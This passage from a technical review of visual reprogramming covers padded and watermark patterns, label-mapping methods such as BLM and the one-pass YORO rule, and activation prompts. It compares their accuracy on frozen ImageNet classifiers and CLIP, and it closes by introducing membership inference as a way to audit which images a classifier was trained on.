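They also tested variants of the method on ResNet-18. The shared pattern alone averaged 46.9% accuracy, and the generator's output added directly to the image, without a shared pattern, averaged 42.6%. A generator that produced one mask for all three colour channels averaged 49.7%.

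None of this helped with telling 196 car models apart. Every layout stayed below 10% accuracy on all three networks, and SMM did worse than most of them.

The array δ is still the same for every image, but it is multiplied by a mask that depends on the image, so the pattern is strictly no longer global. The argument that a linear model can't be reprogrammed fails once the addition varies with the image. A generator that processes the image can also do some of the classifying itself, so high accuracy after training is weaker evidence of what the frozen model contributed. On EuroSAT with ResNet-18, the generator alone reached 89.2%, compared with 84.3% for the shared pattern.

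The user also has to run the generator on every new image instead of adding a stored array. The added computation depends on the generator's design. Enomoto found that BlackVIP's generator took 6.85 times as long to run as the CLIP model it served.

### Several descriptions, several patterns

For CLIP, detail can also be added to the text. In their 2025 work on attributes, Cai and colleagues point out that sentences such as "This is a photo of a British Shorthair" and "This is a photo of a Russian Blue" are nearly identical, so their embeddings are close together. A pattern trained on such sentences has little basis for separating the two breeds.

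Their method, AttrVR, asks GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to describe each class. Some descriptions cover what members of the class typically look like, and others cover what sets the class apart. For each image and each class, the method finds the three closest descriptions of each kind and averages the scores:

s(x, y) = (λ/k) Σ s(x, a) + ((1 − λ)/k) Σ s(x, b)

The sums run over the k closest typical descriptions a and the k closest distinctive descriptions b. In the experiments k is 3 and λ is 0.5, so both kinds count equally. An image's closest descriptions can change as the pattern changes, so the method selects them again in every pass over the data. The pattern is an ordinary padded one, shared by all images.

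Cai, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts*, later split the pattern as well. They found that a single pattern can improve the match with some descriptions while worsening it with others. On a photograph of an artichoke, one trained pattern brought the image closer to the description of the petal colour but further from the description of the stem and leaves. Training can also favour uninformative descriptions. An artichoke and a globe thistle are both large, round and spiky, so a description of that shape matches both well but doesn't help tell them apart.

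Their method, DVP, trains a separate pattern for each group of descriptions. One version uses a language model to name three aspects that matter for the task, such as colour or petal shape, and forms a group for each. The other groups the descriptions by how close their embeddings are. DVP also learns how much each description should count towards its class. A description matches an image if it is among the three descriptions closest to that image, and its weight is its share of all the matches over the class's training images.

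Both papers used CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder and 16 training images per class. The later one left out ImageNet, so the averages cover twelve and eleven datasets:

| Method | Twelve datasets (%) | Eleven datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one sentence per class, no pattern | 61.7 | |
| CLIP, attribute descriptions, no pattern | 68.2 | |
| Pattern laid over the image | 73.5 | 74.4 |
| Padded pattern | 75.7 | 76.5 |
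| AttrVR | 77.7 | 78.5 |
| DVP, automatic groups | | 79.7 |
| DVP, groups by aspect | | 80.1 |

Better descriptions add 6.5 points of accuracy without a pattern but only 2.0 points on top of a padded one, so the text and the pattern partly fix the same mistakes. The pattern still accounts for most of the gain. With AttrVR's descriptions and the same shrunken images, leaving out the pattern lowered average accuracy from 77.7% to 67.0%. Just over half of that loss came from the two datasets of satellite and aerial images. On photographs of food, using the descriptions with full-sized images and no pattern was slightly more accurate (86.5%) than AttrVR (85.9%), possibly because padding shrinks the picture.

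Splitting the pattern adds less. In DVP's ablation, one pattern with learned weights reached 78.7% accuracy, compared with 80.1% for three. Adding patterns without assigning them to groups of descriptions sometimes reduced accuracy, which Cai and colleagues attributed to overfitting. Each group needs its own version of the image, so with three patterns the image encoder has to run three times per image. Li and colleagues' method, which trains in a single pass over the data, has since outscored DVP on average.

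In Cai and colleagues' tests on five versions of CLIP, reprogramming worked better with stronger image encoders only up to ViT-B/16. Their conclusion that it improves with encoder strength doesn't hold for the larger ViT-L/14. Moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 raised zero-shot accuracy from 61.7% to 68.7%, but AttrVR fell from 77.7% to 75.5% and the padded pattern from 75.7% to 71.9%. The pattern laid over the image fell to 61.1%, which is worse than using no pattern. They don't explain the drop. A method that helps a weak model and harms a strong one may only be filling gaps that the stronger model doesn't have, but poorly chosen training settings could also explain the results.

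### When a larger pattern does worse

If a larger family of patterns always has an approximation error at least as low, then a pattern over the whole image should beat a frame. Enomoto tested this on CIFAR-10 with CLIP and found the opposite:

| Pattern | Values | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-pixel frame | 69,840 | 97.5 | 93.7 |
| Whole image | 150,528 | 97.4 | 89.5 |

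The gap between training and test accuracy doubled, from 3.9 points to 7.8. Enomoto reads the flat training accuracy as a sign that adding pixel values to an image has limited power, however many are added. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because training accuracy was already 97.5% and had little room to rise, but it is better evidence of overfitting.

Enomoto then tried several standard remedies on the whole-image pattern, using CIFAR-10 and the flower dataset (102 classes and about 4,000 training images). Dropout, which randomly switches off some features during training, made results slightly worse. Weight decay, which pulls the pattern's values towards zero much as the λ penalty did in 2018, added 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on flowers.

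Altering the training images worked much better. *TrivialAugment* applies one random alteration, such as a rotation or a contrast change, at a random strength. It raised accuracy by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and by 16.3 on flowers, from 53.9% to 70.1%. A similar method, *RandAugment*, reached 72.9% on flowers. The alterations help because the pattern can no longer fit the exact pixels of a few thousand pictures.

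The frame also improved, from 67.8% to 79.8% on flowers, and stayed well ahead of the whole-image pattern even after both received the same remedy. Two newer methods that shrink the image first gained only 1.5 and 3.1 points on flowers, and no method gained more than 1.3 points on CIFAR-10. The 12-point gain is therefore the best case, and it came on a small dataset with a method that overfitted badly.

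Enomoto combined the remedy with a richer way of changing the input, in a method called ACAVP:

x̃ = Affine(x, A) ⊙ σ + M ⊙ δ

The affine step rotates, shifts, shears or shrinks the image using a small learned matrix A. The array σ multiplies the pixel values, which changes brightness and colour, and the pattern δ fills the area that the affine step leaves empty. All three are the same for every image. The method takes 6% as long to run as the CLIP model.

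Over twelve datasets, ACAVP averaged 83.2%, compared with 78.4% for the plain frame and 82.6% for a linear probe. ACAVP and the probe each scored higher on six datasets, though, and ACAVP's higher average comes mainly from house numbers (91.8% against 65.4%). Enomoto took the probe's scores from earlier papers instead of training it with the same altered images, and that training might have improved its scores.

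On versions of CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur and similar damage, ACAVP beat the frame by 7.3 points, compared with 2.6 on clean images. Some of the image alterations used to train ACAVP resemble this damage, and the frame appears to have been trained without them, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new transformations contribute to robustness. ACAVP was still weak on ordinary classifiers, averaging 42.5% on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 even with source classes chosen from the network's predictions.

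### Moving the pattern inside the network

The pixels may be a poor place to add the pattern. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Visual Prompting Reimagined*, where they add the learned array to the output of a layer inside the network. If z is the output of layer l for some image, the next layer receives z + δ, where δ is again the same for all images. They call this an activation prompt. When l = 0, the array is added to the pixels and the method is ordinary watermarking.

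They give two reasons why a deeper layer should be better. Pixels contain much detail that is irrelevant to the class, such as background clutter, while later layers represent more of what distinguishes the classes. An array at layer l also needs gradients only back to that layer, so training takes less compute.

ResNets did best with the array in a deep layer, while vision transformers did best with it in an early layer. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to how early each architecture starts to represent the image as a whole. Early convolutional layers respond to local colours and textures, and only later layers respond to objects and scenes. A transformer can relate distant parts of the image from its first layers.

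They also prove a result for a simplified transformer with two layers and P image patches, only one of which matters for the label. In their analysis, a number of training images proportional to P is enough when the array is added at the first layer, but the second layer requires a number proportional to P² log P. This supports the preference for early layers in transformers, but the theorem compares only the two layers inside the network, so it doesn't show that pixels are a bad place for the array.

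In the main experiment, they trained each method on 19 datasets. Normalisation tuning, one of the comparisons, adjusts only the scaling and shifting constants in the network's normalisation layers. The table gives average accuracy on those datasets, and the memory and time per pass over the data for CIFAR-10:

| Method | ResNet-101 accuracy (%) | Memory (GB) | Seconds | ViT-L/16 accuracy (%) | Memory (GB) | Seconds |
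|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 75.8 | 6.2 | 39 | 85.2 | 9.7 | 121 |
| Pixel pattern | 76.0 | 12.2 | 72 | 87.5 | 35.9 | 280 |
| Normalisation tuning | 79.8 | 11.7 | 83 | 88.5 | 29.5 | 285 |
| Activation prompt | 80.5 | 6.3 | 41 | 89.2 | 31.6 | 262 |
| Fine-tuning everything | 91.7 | 10.3 | 118 | 92.3 | 41.5 | 520 |

On ResNet-101, moving the array inside the network gained 4.4 points and roughly halved the memory and training time. On the transformer, where the best layer is near the input, the gain was 1.6 points and the savings were modest. Zhang and colleagues state that activation prompts did better on all 19 datasets, but on the transformer the pixel pattern was slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of water and land birds. With only 1,000 training images per dataset, the gains were similar, at 4.3 points for ResNet-101 and just over one for the transformer.

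The pixel pattern's scores here are surprisingly high for an ordinary classifier. It scored 51.0% on car models with ResNet-101, while Cai and colleagues never got above 10% on that task. Zhang and colleagues probably trained a new output layer, as in a linear probe, together with the pattern. If so, the pattern added only 0.3 points to the probe's score on ResNet-101 and used about twice the memory.

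This is good evidence that a pixel pattern is an inefficient way to adapt a network when its internal layers are accessible. The claim that input patterns have "intrinsic limitations" is harder to establish. A user who can add the array at any layer, including the pixels, can in principle do at least as well as with pixels alone. But at one fixed deeper layer, neither method can reproduce everything the other does. An array added there changes the layer by the same amount for every image, while a pixel pattern interacts with the image in earlier layers, so its effect on that layer varies between images. An array added right before the output could only add constants to the logits, as an input pattern does in a linear model.

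On small networks such as ResNet-18, activation prompts beat the pixel pattern but not normalisation tuning. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the prompts mainly direct what the network already learned instead of teaching it anything new. Even on the larger ResNet-101, they were 11 points behind fine-tuning.

Input-only methods have the advantage that a finished pattern can be used without access to the model's internals. A customer of a hosted service can add a pixel pattern to an image, but can't apply an activation prompt unless the provider allows it. Bahng and colleagues imagine a pedestrian who wears a pattern that makes them easier for self-driving cars to detect, without any access to the cars' software. Adding a frame also takes only about a thousandth of the time that CLIP needs to process the image.

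A pixel pattern also doesn't get larger when the model does, and users can combine it with changes inside the model. Cai and colleagues found that adding SMM to a ResNet-50 with a retrained last layer raised average accuracy by about 4 points. The gain was largest on house numbers, where accuracy rose from 63.5% to 86.9%.

Changing the input seems most useful for very small images, which look distorted when enlarged. Cai and colleagues compared SMM with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to its weights. They applied each method to a large vision transformer with a 384 × 384 input, also retraining its last layer, for ten passes over the data. On four datasets of 32 × 32 images, SMM averaged 90.0% accuracy and LoRA 77.9%. On seven datasets of 128 × 128 images, they were nearly equal, at 83.5% and 83.4%.

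## How much the pattern adds once the outputs are read well

A reprogrammed classifier's accuracy depends on both the pattern and the label mapping, and most experiments adjust the two together. A low score may then mean either that the network can't tell the target classes apart or only that the mapping discards information the logits contain. Li and colleagues separated these possibilities by leaving the pattern at its starting value and fitting a better mapping. Their method, YORO, takes one pass over the training images, and on most datasets it beats patterns that other researchers trained for 200 passes.

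### From arbitrary pairs to weighted sums

Suppose that an ImageNet classifier has to tell automobiles from trucks, with 20 training pictures of each. ImageNet has no class for either, but it has several kinds of vehicle. Before any pattern training, the network's predictions might look like this (the counts are invented):

| Predicted source class | 20 automobiles | 20 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Garbage truck | 2 | 8 |
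| Minivan | 4 | 1 |
| Moving van | 9 | 10 |
| Sports car | 5 | 1 |

An arbitrary mapping is chosen without the table. If it assigns the source classes in order, as Elsayed and colleagues did, "garbage truck" stands for automobile and "minivan" for truck, so the pattern has to push both kinds of picture away from the classes they already resemble.

Frequency-based mapping, which Tsai and colleagues used for their black-box method, uses the counts once, before training. The one-to-one version pairs the source and target classes with the largest count, removes both, and repeats. Here the largest count is 10, so "moving van" is paired with truck. The network also classifies automobiles as "moving van" most often, but that class is already taken, so automobile is paired with "sports car". These two pairs match 15 of the 40 predictions. Pairing automobile with "moving van" and truck with "garbage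 truck" would match 17, but the method can't choose these pairs because it always takes the largest count first.

Chen, Yao and colleagues, in *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting* (2023), found that training the pattern changes the counts. On a flower dataset, the best source class for several flowers changed during training, so the original pairing was out of date. Their method, ILM-VP, repeats the count and the pairing after every pass over the data. Suppose that after one pass the network labels 11 of the trucks "garbage truck" and only 7 "moving van", while the automobile column stays the same. The largest count is now 11, so "garbage truck" stands for truck, and automobile gets "moving van". The next pass trains the pattern with the new pairs.

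Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming*, dropped the pairs altogether. They had found the moving-van problem on real data, when a frequency-based mapping for CIFAR-10 gave that class to trucks and left automobiles with a worse match. Their method, BLM, lets every source class s contribute to every target class t with a weight

ω(s, t) ∝ count(s, t) / ( count(s) + λ )

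Here count(s, t) is an entry in the table and count(s) is the total of its row. The constant λ, set to 1, prevents division by zero and reduces the weight of source classes that the network rarely predicts. The method then rescales each target class's weights so that they add up to one. For the original counts, the weights are:

| Source class | Weight for automobile | Weight for truck |
|---|---|---|
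| Garbage truck | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Minivan | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Moving van | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Sports car | 0.35 | 0.09 |

"Moving van" is the most common prediction for both kinds of picture, but it does little to distinguish them, so BLM gives other classes more weight. The score for a target class is the weighted sum of the logits. Suppose a picture has logits of 2, 6, 8 and 5, in the order of the table. The frequency-based mapping compares only the 8 for "moving van" with the 5 for "sports car" and predicts "truck". BLM also uses the high minivan logit, so it scores automobile 5.7 and truck 4.7 and predicts "automobile".

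A variant called BLM+ adds up predicted probabilities instead of counting only the top prediction. It uses the K most likely source classes for each image, where K is 15% of the number of target classes, rounded down. For 102 kinds of flower, K is 15. BLM and BLM+ both recompute the mapping after every pass, as ILM-VP does.

The method is only loosely Bayesian, despite its name. The derivation starts by writing the probability of a target class as a sum over source classes, where each term is the probability of the source class times the probability of the target class given that source class. But the method multiplies the weights by logits instead of probabilities, and it rescales the weights within each target class, so they are no longer conditional probabilities.

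Cai and colleagues also prove, for two source and two target classes, that a weighted mapping can be at least as accurate as a one-to-one mapping. In one of their two cases, the one-to-one mapping is wrong for at least half the images of each class. Swapping its pairs would then be at least as accurate as any weighting. The proof therefore gives little reason to prefer weights, and the experiments are better evidence for them.

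### What the mapping alone is worth

Cai and colleagues compared these rules on twelve datasets, using the padded layout and training the pattern for 200 passes each time. They also tried a learned linear mapping, a layer of weights from the 1,000 logits to the target classes that training adjusts together with the pattern. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Mapping | ResNet-18, ImageNet | ResNeXt-101, Instagram |
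|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 27.2 | not tested |
| Frequency-based pairs | 37.2 | 47.6 |
| ILM-VP | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| BLM | 45.3 | 53.2 |
| BLM+ | 46.7 | 53.8 |
| Learned linear mapping | 56.3 | 71.9 |

On ResNet-18, the choice of mapping changed average accuracy by 29 points, with the same layout and length of pattern training. The improvement was greatest on datasets with many classes. BLM+ reached 50.1% accuracy on the flower dataset, which has 102 classes, compared with 27.9% for ILM-VP, but it was a point worse on house numbers, which has ten.

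The better mappings are also easier to understand. ILM-VP paired the spear thistle with "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, and the marigold with "orange". BLM gave "airplane" high weights for great white shark, hammerhead and stingray, which have a similar outline. These pairs suggest that the pattern can build on resemblances the network already detects.

On CLIP, whose text encoder supplies an output for each class, the mapping matters much less. Cai and colleagues wrote many sentences for each class and treated them as source classes. With a trained 30-pixel frame, BLM+ reached 79.3% over the twelve datasets, compared with 77.9% for one fixed sentence per class.

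Two papers from 2023 had already suggested that the pattern gets too much credit. On STL10, a set of photographs that resemble ImageNet's, *From Visual Prompt Learning to Zero-Shot Transfer* found that a ResNet-50 reached 77.8% accuracy with a poor pattern and a well-chosen mapping, but only 47.3% with a good pattern and a random mapping. *AutoVP* tested its pipeline without the pattern and found that, with small source models, most of the improvement came from the fully connected output layer and the pattern could act as noise.

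### A linear rule from one pass

All the mappings above except the learned one use only the network's top few predictions. YORO uses the whole vector of logits. It assumes that the logit vectors for each target class are normally distributed around that class's mean, with the same covariance for every class. This method is linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936.

Write zᵢ for the logit vector of training image i, yᵢ for its class, n_c for the number of images in class c, n for the total and k for the number of classes. The class means and the shared covariance are

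μ_c = (1/n_c) Σ zᵢ, over the images in class c

Σ̂ = (1/(n − k)) Σᵢ (zᵢ − μ_yᵢ)(zᵢ − μ_yᵢ)ᵀ

The diagonal of the matrix Σ̂ holds the variance of each logit within a class. The other entries show which logits rise and fall together. The score for class c follows from Bayes' rule:

g_c(z) = zᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ μ_c − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ μ_c + log π_c

where π_c is the share of training images in class c. The prediction is the class with the highest score. The first term is a weighted sum of the logits, and the other two don't depend on the image, so this is a linear mapping with a constant for each class. YORO computes it without gradients. One pass is enough because the formulas need only the number of images in each class, the sum of their logit vectors, and a running total of the products of pairs of logits.

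For example, suppose that a network has two logits and that there are four training images, two each of classes A and B:

| Logits | Class | 5z₁ − 4z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 5) | A | 20 |
| (4, 3) | A | 8 |
| (4, 6) | B | −4 |
| (2, 2) | B | 2 |

The means are (6, 4) for A and (3, 4) for B. The images of class A lie at (2, 1) and (−2, −1) from their mean, and those of class B at (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Each logit therefore has a squared deviation of 10 in total, and the products of the paired deviations add up to 8. Dividing by n − k = 2 gives

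Σ̂ = [5 4; 4 5], with inverse (1/9) · [5 −4; −4 5]

The weights are (14, −4)/9 for A and (−1, 8)/9 for B. Subtracting the two scores and simplifying shows that the answer is A when 5z₁ − 4z₂ exceeds 6.5, which is right for all four images. Picking the nearest mean would compare z₁ with 4.5 and get (4, 3) wrong.

The second logit, z₂, averages 4 in both classes, so it does not help predict the class on its own. It still gets a negative weight because it rises and falls with the first logit, z₁. A high z₂ suggests that part of a high z₁ comes from this shared movement, and the rule subtracts that part. The counting methods cannot do this because their weights are never negative.

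With 1,000 logits, the covariance has 500,500 distinct entries, and the texture dataset has 2,820 training images. Such an estimate is noisy, and the inverse magnifies the noise in directions with little variance. YORO therefore shrinks the covariance:

Σ̂_ρ = (1 − ρ) Σ̂ + ρ v I

Here v is the average variance of the logits, I is the identity matrix, and ρ lies between 0 and 1. In the example v is 5, so the variances stay at 5 and the covariance drops from 4 to 4(1 − ρ). At ρ = 1, the rule ignores the correlation and becomes the nearest-mean rule. Li and colleagues try six values of ρ and keep the one with the best accuracy on validation images set aside from training. In tests on CLIP with 16 training images per class, average accuracy was 77.2% with shrinkage and 72.7% without.

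### Nearly a linear probe

Watermarking gives the cleanest comparison, because every method enlarges the images to fill the input. YORO's pattern starts at zero, so its network sees the plain enlarged image. The table shows test accuracy in percent on ResNet-18. Li and colleagues took the BLM+ and learned-mapping scores from Cai and colleagues, who trained a pattern for 200 passes. The linear probe scores come from Chen and colleagues, who used the same datasets:

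| Dataset | BLM+, trained pattern | Learned linear mapping, trained pattern | YORO, no training | YORO, 20 passes of pattern training | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 78.8 | 83.7 | 60.6 | 84.7 | 65.0 |
| Traffic signs | 82.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 | 84.5 | 77.4 |
| Car models | 7.4 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 38.6 | 33.8 |
| Flowers | 44.1 | 82.4 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Textures | 43.0 | 48.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 60.0 |
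| Human actions | 35.4 | 53.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 63.2 |
| Food | 22.9 | 30.4 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 50.6 |
| Satellite images | 84.8 | 89.2 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 93.8 |
| Pets | 73.3 | 77.6 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.2 |
| Scenes | 19.4 | 32.9 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.7 | 71.7 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 63.3 |
| Average | 50.7 | 60.8 | 69.1 | 71.9 | 67.9 |

YORO without a trained pattern beats the learned linear mapping with one by 8.3 points on average, and on ten of the twelve datasets. Joint training could have reached a zero pattern with YORO's weights, so the learned mapping's lower score must come from how training went. Overfitting is a likely cause. On both CIFAR datasets, the learned mapping also scored below BLM+, although training could have reached BLM+'s weights. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the pattern was useless in the older method.

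Li and colleagues don't compare their method with a linear probe, its closest relative. ResNet-18 computes its 1,000 logits from 512 internal features with one linear layer, so any linear rule on the logits is also a linear rule on the features. The reverse is also true unless the layer loses some of the 512 directions. YORO and the probe can therefore produce essentially the same classifiers, but they fit them differently. Their scores are within 2.5 points of each other on nine datasets and never more than six apart. The one-pass mapping is a good way to fit a linear probe through a network's outputs when its internal features aren't available. However, it requires all the logits, and some services return only a few top classes.

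The better test of the pattern is to compare YORO with and without pattern training. The version with it, YORO-FP, trains the pattern by backpropagation for 20 more passes, keeping the mapping fixed within each pass. At the end of a pass, it recomputes the mapping and blends 10% of the new one with 90% of the old. It then keeps whichever version did best on validation images, including the untrained one. Pattern training raises average accuracy by 2.8 points, and about 98% of that gain comes from house numbers and traffic signs. Reported accuracy doesn't change on nine datasets.

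Across fourteen datasets with three repetitions each, validation selected the untrained pattern in 78.6% of the watermarking runs on ResNet-18 and 54.8% of the padding runs. With padding, pattern training took about 21 times as long for an average gain of 0.6 points. The pattern was trained for only twenty passes, so a longer or better-tuned schedule might have gained more. But the 200 passes used for the learned mapping didn't help it on most of these datasets either.

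### Why the padding comparison is less clean

Li and colleagues also report a larger gain for padding, with YORO scoring 68.6%, BLM+ 46.7% and the learned mapping 56.3%. They copied the BLM+ and learned mapping scores from Cai and colleagues, who had padded the pictures at their original sizes, whereas YORO resized them first.

Without resizing, YORO still beat BLM+ by 8 points on ResNet-18, but it scored 54.7%, against 56.3% for the learned mapping with a trained pattern. The gap was wider on ResNeXt-101, where YORO scored 67.4% and the learned mapping 71.9%. After twenty passes of pattern training, YORO reached 57.0% on ResNet-18 and 71.4% on ResNeXt-101, about level with the learned mapping.

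Picture size explains most of the difference on ResNet-18. On the eight datasets with 128-pixel pictures, YORO without a trained pattern beat the learned mapping on all but the satellite images, by 6 points on average. On the four datasets with 32-pixel pictures, it lost by 17 points on average. A tiny picture in a mostly blank input looks unlike the photographs the network learned from, and a trained border seems to make up for some of that. Enlarging the picture often works better and needs no training. When Li and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, YORO's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 86.2%, while the learned mapping with a trained border had reached 72.1% at the original size.

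### House numbers and the limits of the readout

The house-number dataset is the clear exception. Its photographs show digits, and an ImageNet network has no digit classes. A linear rule can only use differences between digits that reach the logits. A pattern acts before the network's nonlinear layers, so it can change which differences reach the logits.

Li and colleagues tested this by freezing YORO's mapping and training only the pattern, so that no improvement could come from a better readout:

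| Network and layout | YORO, no training | Pattern trained, mapping frozen | Both updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, watermarking | 60.6 | 83.4 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-18, padding | 72.3 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| ResNeXt-101, padding | 56.5 | 63.3 | 68.6 |

With watermarking, the pattern alone provides 22.8 of the 24.1 points gained. The pattern adds much less with padding, where it has about a quarter as many values and can't change the digits themselves. Even before any training, shrinking the picture inside a border raised YORO's accuracy by almost 12 points, so how an image is placed in the input can matter as much as a modest amount of learning.

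The linear probe also does badly here. Chen and colleagues got 65.0% with ResNet-18 and only 51.0% with the much larger ResNeXt-101, whose features are usually better. Fine-tuning the whole ResNet-18 reached 96.5%, about 12 points above the best pattern.

The results on traffic signs follow the same trend, with smaller differences. Training the pattern with watermarking raised YORO's accuracy from 75.9% to 84.5%, but the learned mapping reached 89.5% with 200 passes, so 20 passes were not enough, at least for this dataset.

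### Where the one-pass rule loses on CLIP

For CLIP, YORO uses 20 written descriptions of each class, taken from the DVP experiments, and treats the similarity between the image and each description as a logit. With 16 training images per class, YORO averaged 77.2% accuracy across eleven datasets and four versions of CLIP, compared with 71.4% for DVP. Adding pattern training lowered YORO's average slightly, to 77.0%. YORO was also much faster than DVP. On flowers with the ViT-B/32 version, it took 17 seconds and reached 94.0%, while DVP took over an hour and reached 80.9%.

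The advantage over DVP shrinks as the image encoder improves, from 8.4 points on the ResNet-50 version to 1.5 on ViT-B/16. YORO also loses on some datasets. On satellite images with ViT-B/32 it scored 82.3%, behind all four earlier methods, each of which trains a pattern:

| Method, CLIP ViT-B/32 | Satellite images | Food | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked pattern | 85.9 | 75.0 | 86.8 |
| Padded pattern | 85.6 | 75.7 | 84.7 |
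| AttrVR | 88.6 | 77.2 | 89.8 |
| DVP | 88.5 | 77.0 | 89.2 |
| YORO | 82.3 | 75.1 | 87.9 |
| YORO with pattern training | 82.1 | 75.1 | 87.5 |

The likely reason is that YORO has to learn from the training images which description belongs to which class. AttrVR and DVP keep each description tied to its class, so they start from what CLIP has already learned about the words. For ten classes of satellite image, YORO has 160 training pictures to learn from. The similarities are also linear functions of a single image embedding, so YORO's rule is again a linear classifier on that embedding, and the descriptions influence it only through the shrinkage. CLIP has learned the names of foods and pet breeds well, and discarding that information lowers accuracy. On aircraft models, where CLIP does poorly from descriptions, YORO scores 10 points higher than DVP.

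This doesn't explain everything, because YORO beats DVP by almost 11 points on the same satellite images with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The patterns started from a much weaker model there and reached only 72.2%.

### Predicting when a pattern is worth training

If a pattern helps on only a few datasets, it would be useful to know which ones before training. Tsao, Hsiung and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Visual Prompting Outperform Linear Probing for Vision-Language Models?*, proposed a test that compares how well each approach can explain the labels. Their score is a log-likelihood ratio:

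LLR = log p(labels | pattern) − log p(labels | linear probe)

A positive score favours the pattern, and a negative one favours the probe. Each likelihood comes from a linear model on top of the frozen network. For the probe, its inputs are the internal features. For the pattern, they are the network's outputs for patterned images. The linear model's weights are unknown, so the method averages the likelihood over all possible weights:

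p(y | F, α, β) = ∫ p(w | α) p(y | F, w, β) dw

The evidence is the probability of the training labels y given the matrix F of training-image features, averaged over possible weights w. It has a closed formula. The constants α and β set how large the weights tend to be and how noisy the labels are, and the method picks the values that maximise the evidence. Features score higher when they explain the labels for many choices of weights than when the fit depends on one lucky choice.

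In principle, computing the pattern's likelihood requires a trained pattern, which would defeat the purpose of the test. Tsao and colleagues instead use four substitutes that take less computation. The first is random noise, and the second sets each pixel value to 1 if the loss gradient there is negative and to 0 otherwise. The other two are patterns trained for one or five passes over about 1,000 images. With CLIP on satellite images, the whole test took 22 to 33 seconds, compared with 2,370 seconds to train a linear probe.

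They ran it on twelve datasets for each of five networks and counted how often the sign of the score matched the approach that had actually done better:

| Network | No pattern | Random noise | Gradient-based | One pass | Five passes | Fully trained pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| ViT-B/16 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
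| Swin-T | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The test works well on the two vision transformers trained on ImageNet (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T) but is not much better than guessing on ResNet-18. On CLIP, the pattern beat the probe on six of the twelve datasets, and coin tosses would get nine or more of the twelve right about 7% of the time. One of the six wins was on CIFAR-10, by 95.2% to 95.0%, a margin so small that the correct answer is close to arbitrary. For some networks, the accuracies for the pattern and the probe come from different papers, so differences in training could decide the close cases.

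Tsao and colleagues average the log of the evidence over possible patterns, but the quantity they define is the log of the average, which is never smaller. Their score therefore somewhat understates the case for using a pattern.

The largest differences agree with YORO's results. On CLIP, the pattern combined with a fully connected output mapping beat the probe 93.1% to 65.4% on house numbers and 93.4% to 85.8% on traffic signs. It lost by more than 7 points on flowers and by more than 10 on textures and human actions. Tsao and colleagues attribute this to how far the images are from the source data. In their account, the picture dominates the network's response to familiar images and a pattern interferes, while on unfamiliar images the pattern supplies much of the signal, especially in early layers.

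A fast closed-form probe makes the test less useful in practice. The test's hundredfold speed-up is relative to a probe trained slowly by gradient descent, and YORO gets a comparable classifier in seconds. The user could then use a few passes to train a pattern and check validation accuracy directly. The test would still save time on very large models, or when the user has many datasets to rank.

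### Whether a method without a pattern is still reprogramming

Li and colleagues present YORO as visual reprogramming, and it fits some definitions. Chen and colleagues, for example, describe reprogramming as adding an input transformation, an output transformation or both to a fixed model. YORO applies an ImageNet classifier to a new task without changing its weights, and it needs only the model's outputs. Its only input transformation is resizing the image.

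No input pattern can reprogram a linear model, but YORO could reverse such a model's answers immediately by fitting a negative weight to its score. YORO can therefore succeed where reprogramming in the 2018 sense is impossible. It measures what a linear rule can extract from a network's outputs, whereas a trained pattern measures how far the input can redirect the network's computation.

The boundary between learning an input pattern and learning a readout of the outputs is getting harder to draw. *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization* (2026) describes a method for CLIP that models the relations between classes and outperforms earlier reprogramming methods on eleven benchmarks. After training, the whole adaptation reduces exactly to a single linear classifier. Whether this counts as reprogramming hardly matters to someone who only wants a working classifier.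 It matters when researchers treat accuracy after reprogramming as a sign of how flexible, overfitted or tampered with the frozen model is. A high score could come entirely from the readout, so such a study needs to report accuracy with both an untrained and a trained pattern.

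## Using a learned pattern to expose overfitting

A learned pattern can also help reveal which images a frozen classifier was trained on. In *Repromia*, Huang, Wang and Wang (2026) train one pattern for this purpose and add it to every image. Their method, ReproMIA, is meant to widen the difference between the classifier's responses to its training images and its responses to new ones, not to give it new classes. As with a reprogrammed classifier, the results have to be compared with a test that uses no pattern.

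### Membership inference as an audit

Researchers call the records in a model's training data members and all other records non-members. A membership inference test uses the model's outputs to compute a score for a record and predicts "member" if the score passes a threshold.

Whether a record was in the training set can be sensitive information. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on patients with a particular disease, where membership reveals the diagnosis. An auditor can also run the membership test on records whose status is already known. The success rate then measures how much the model's behaviour depends on which records it saw.

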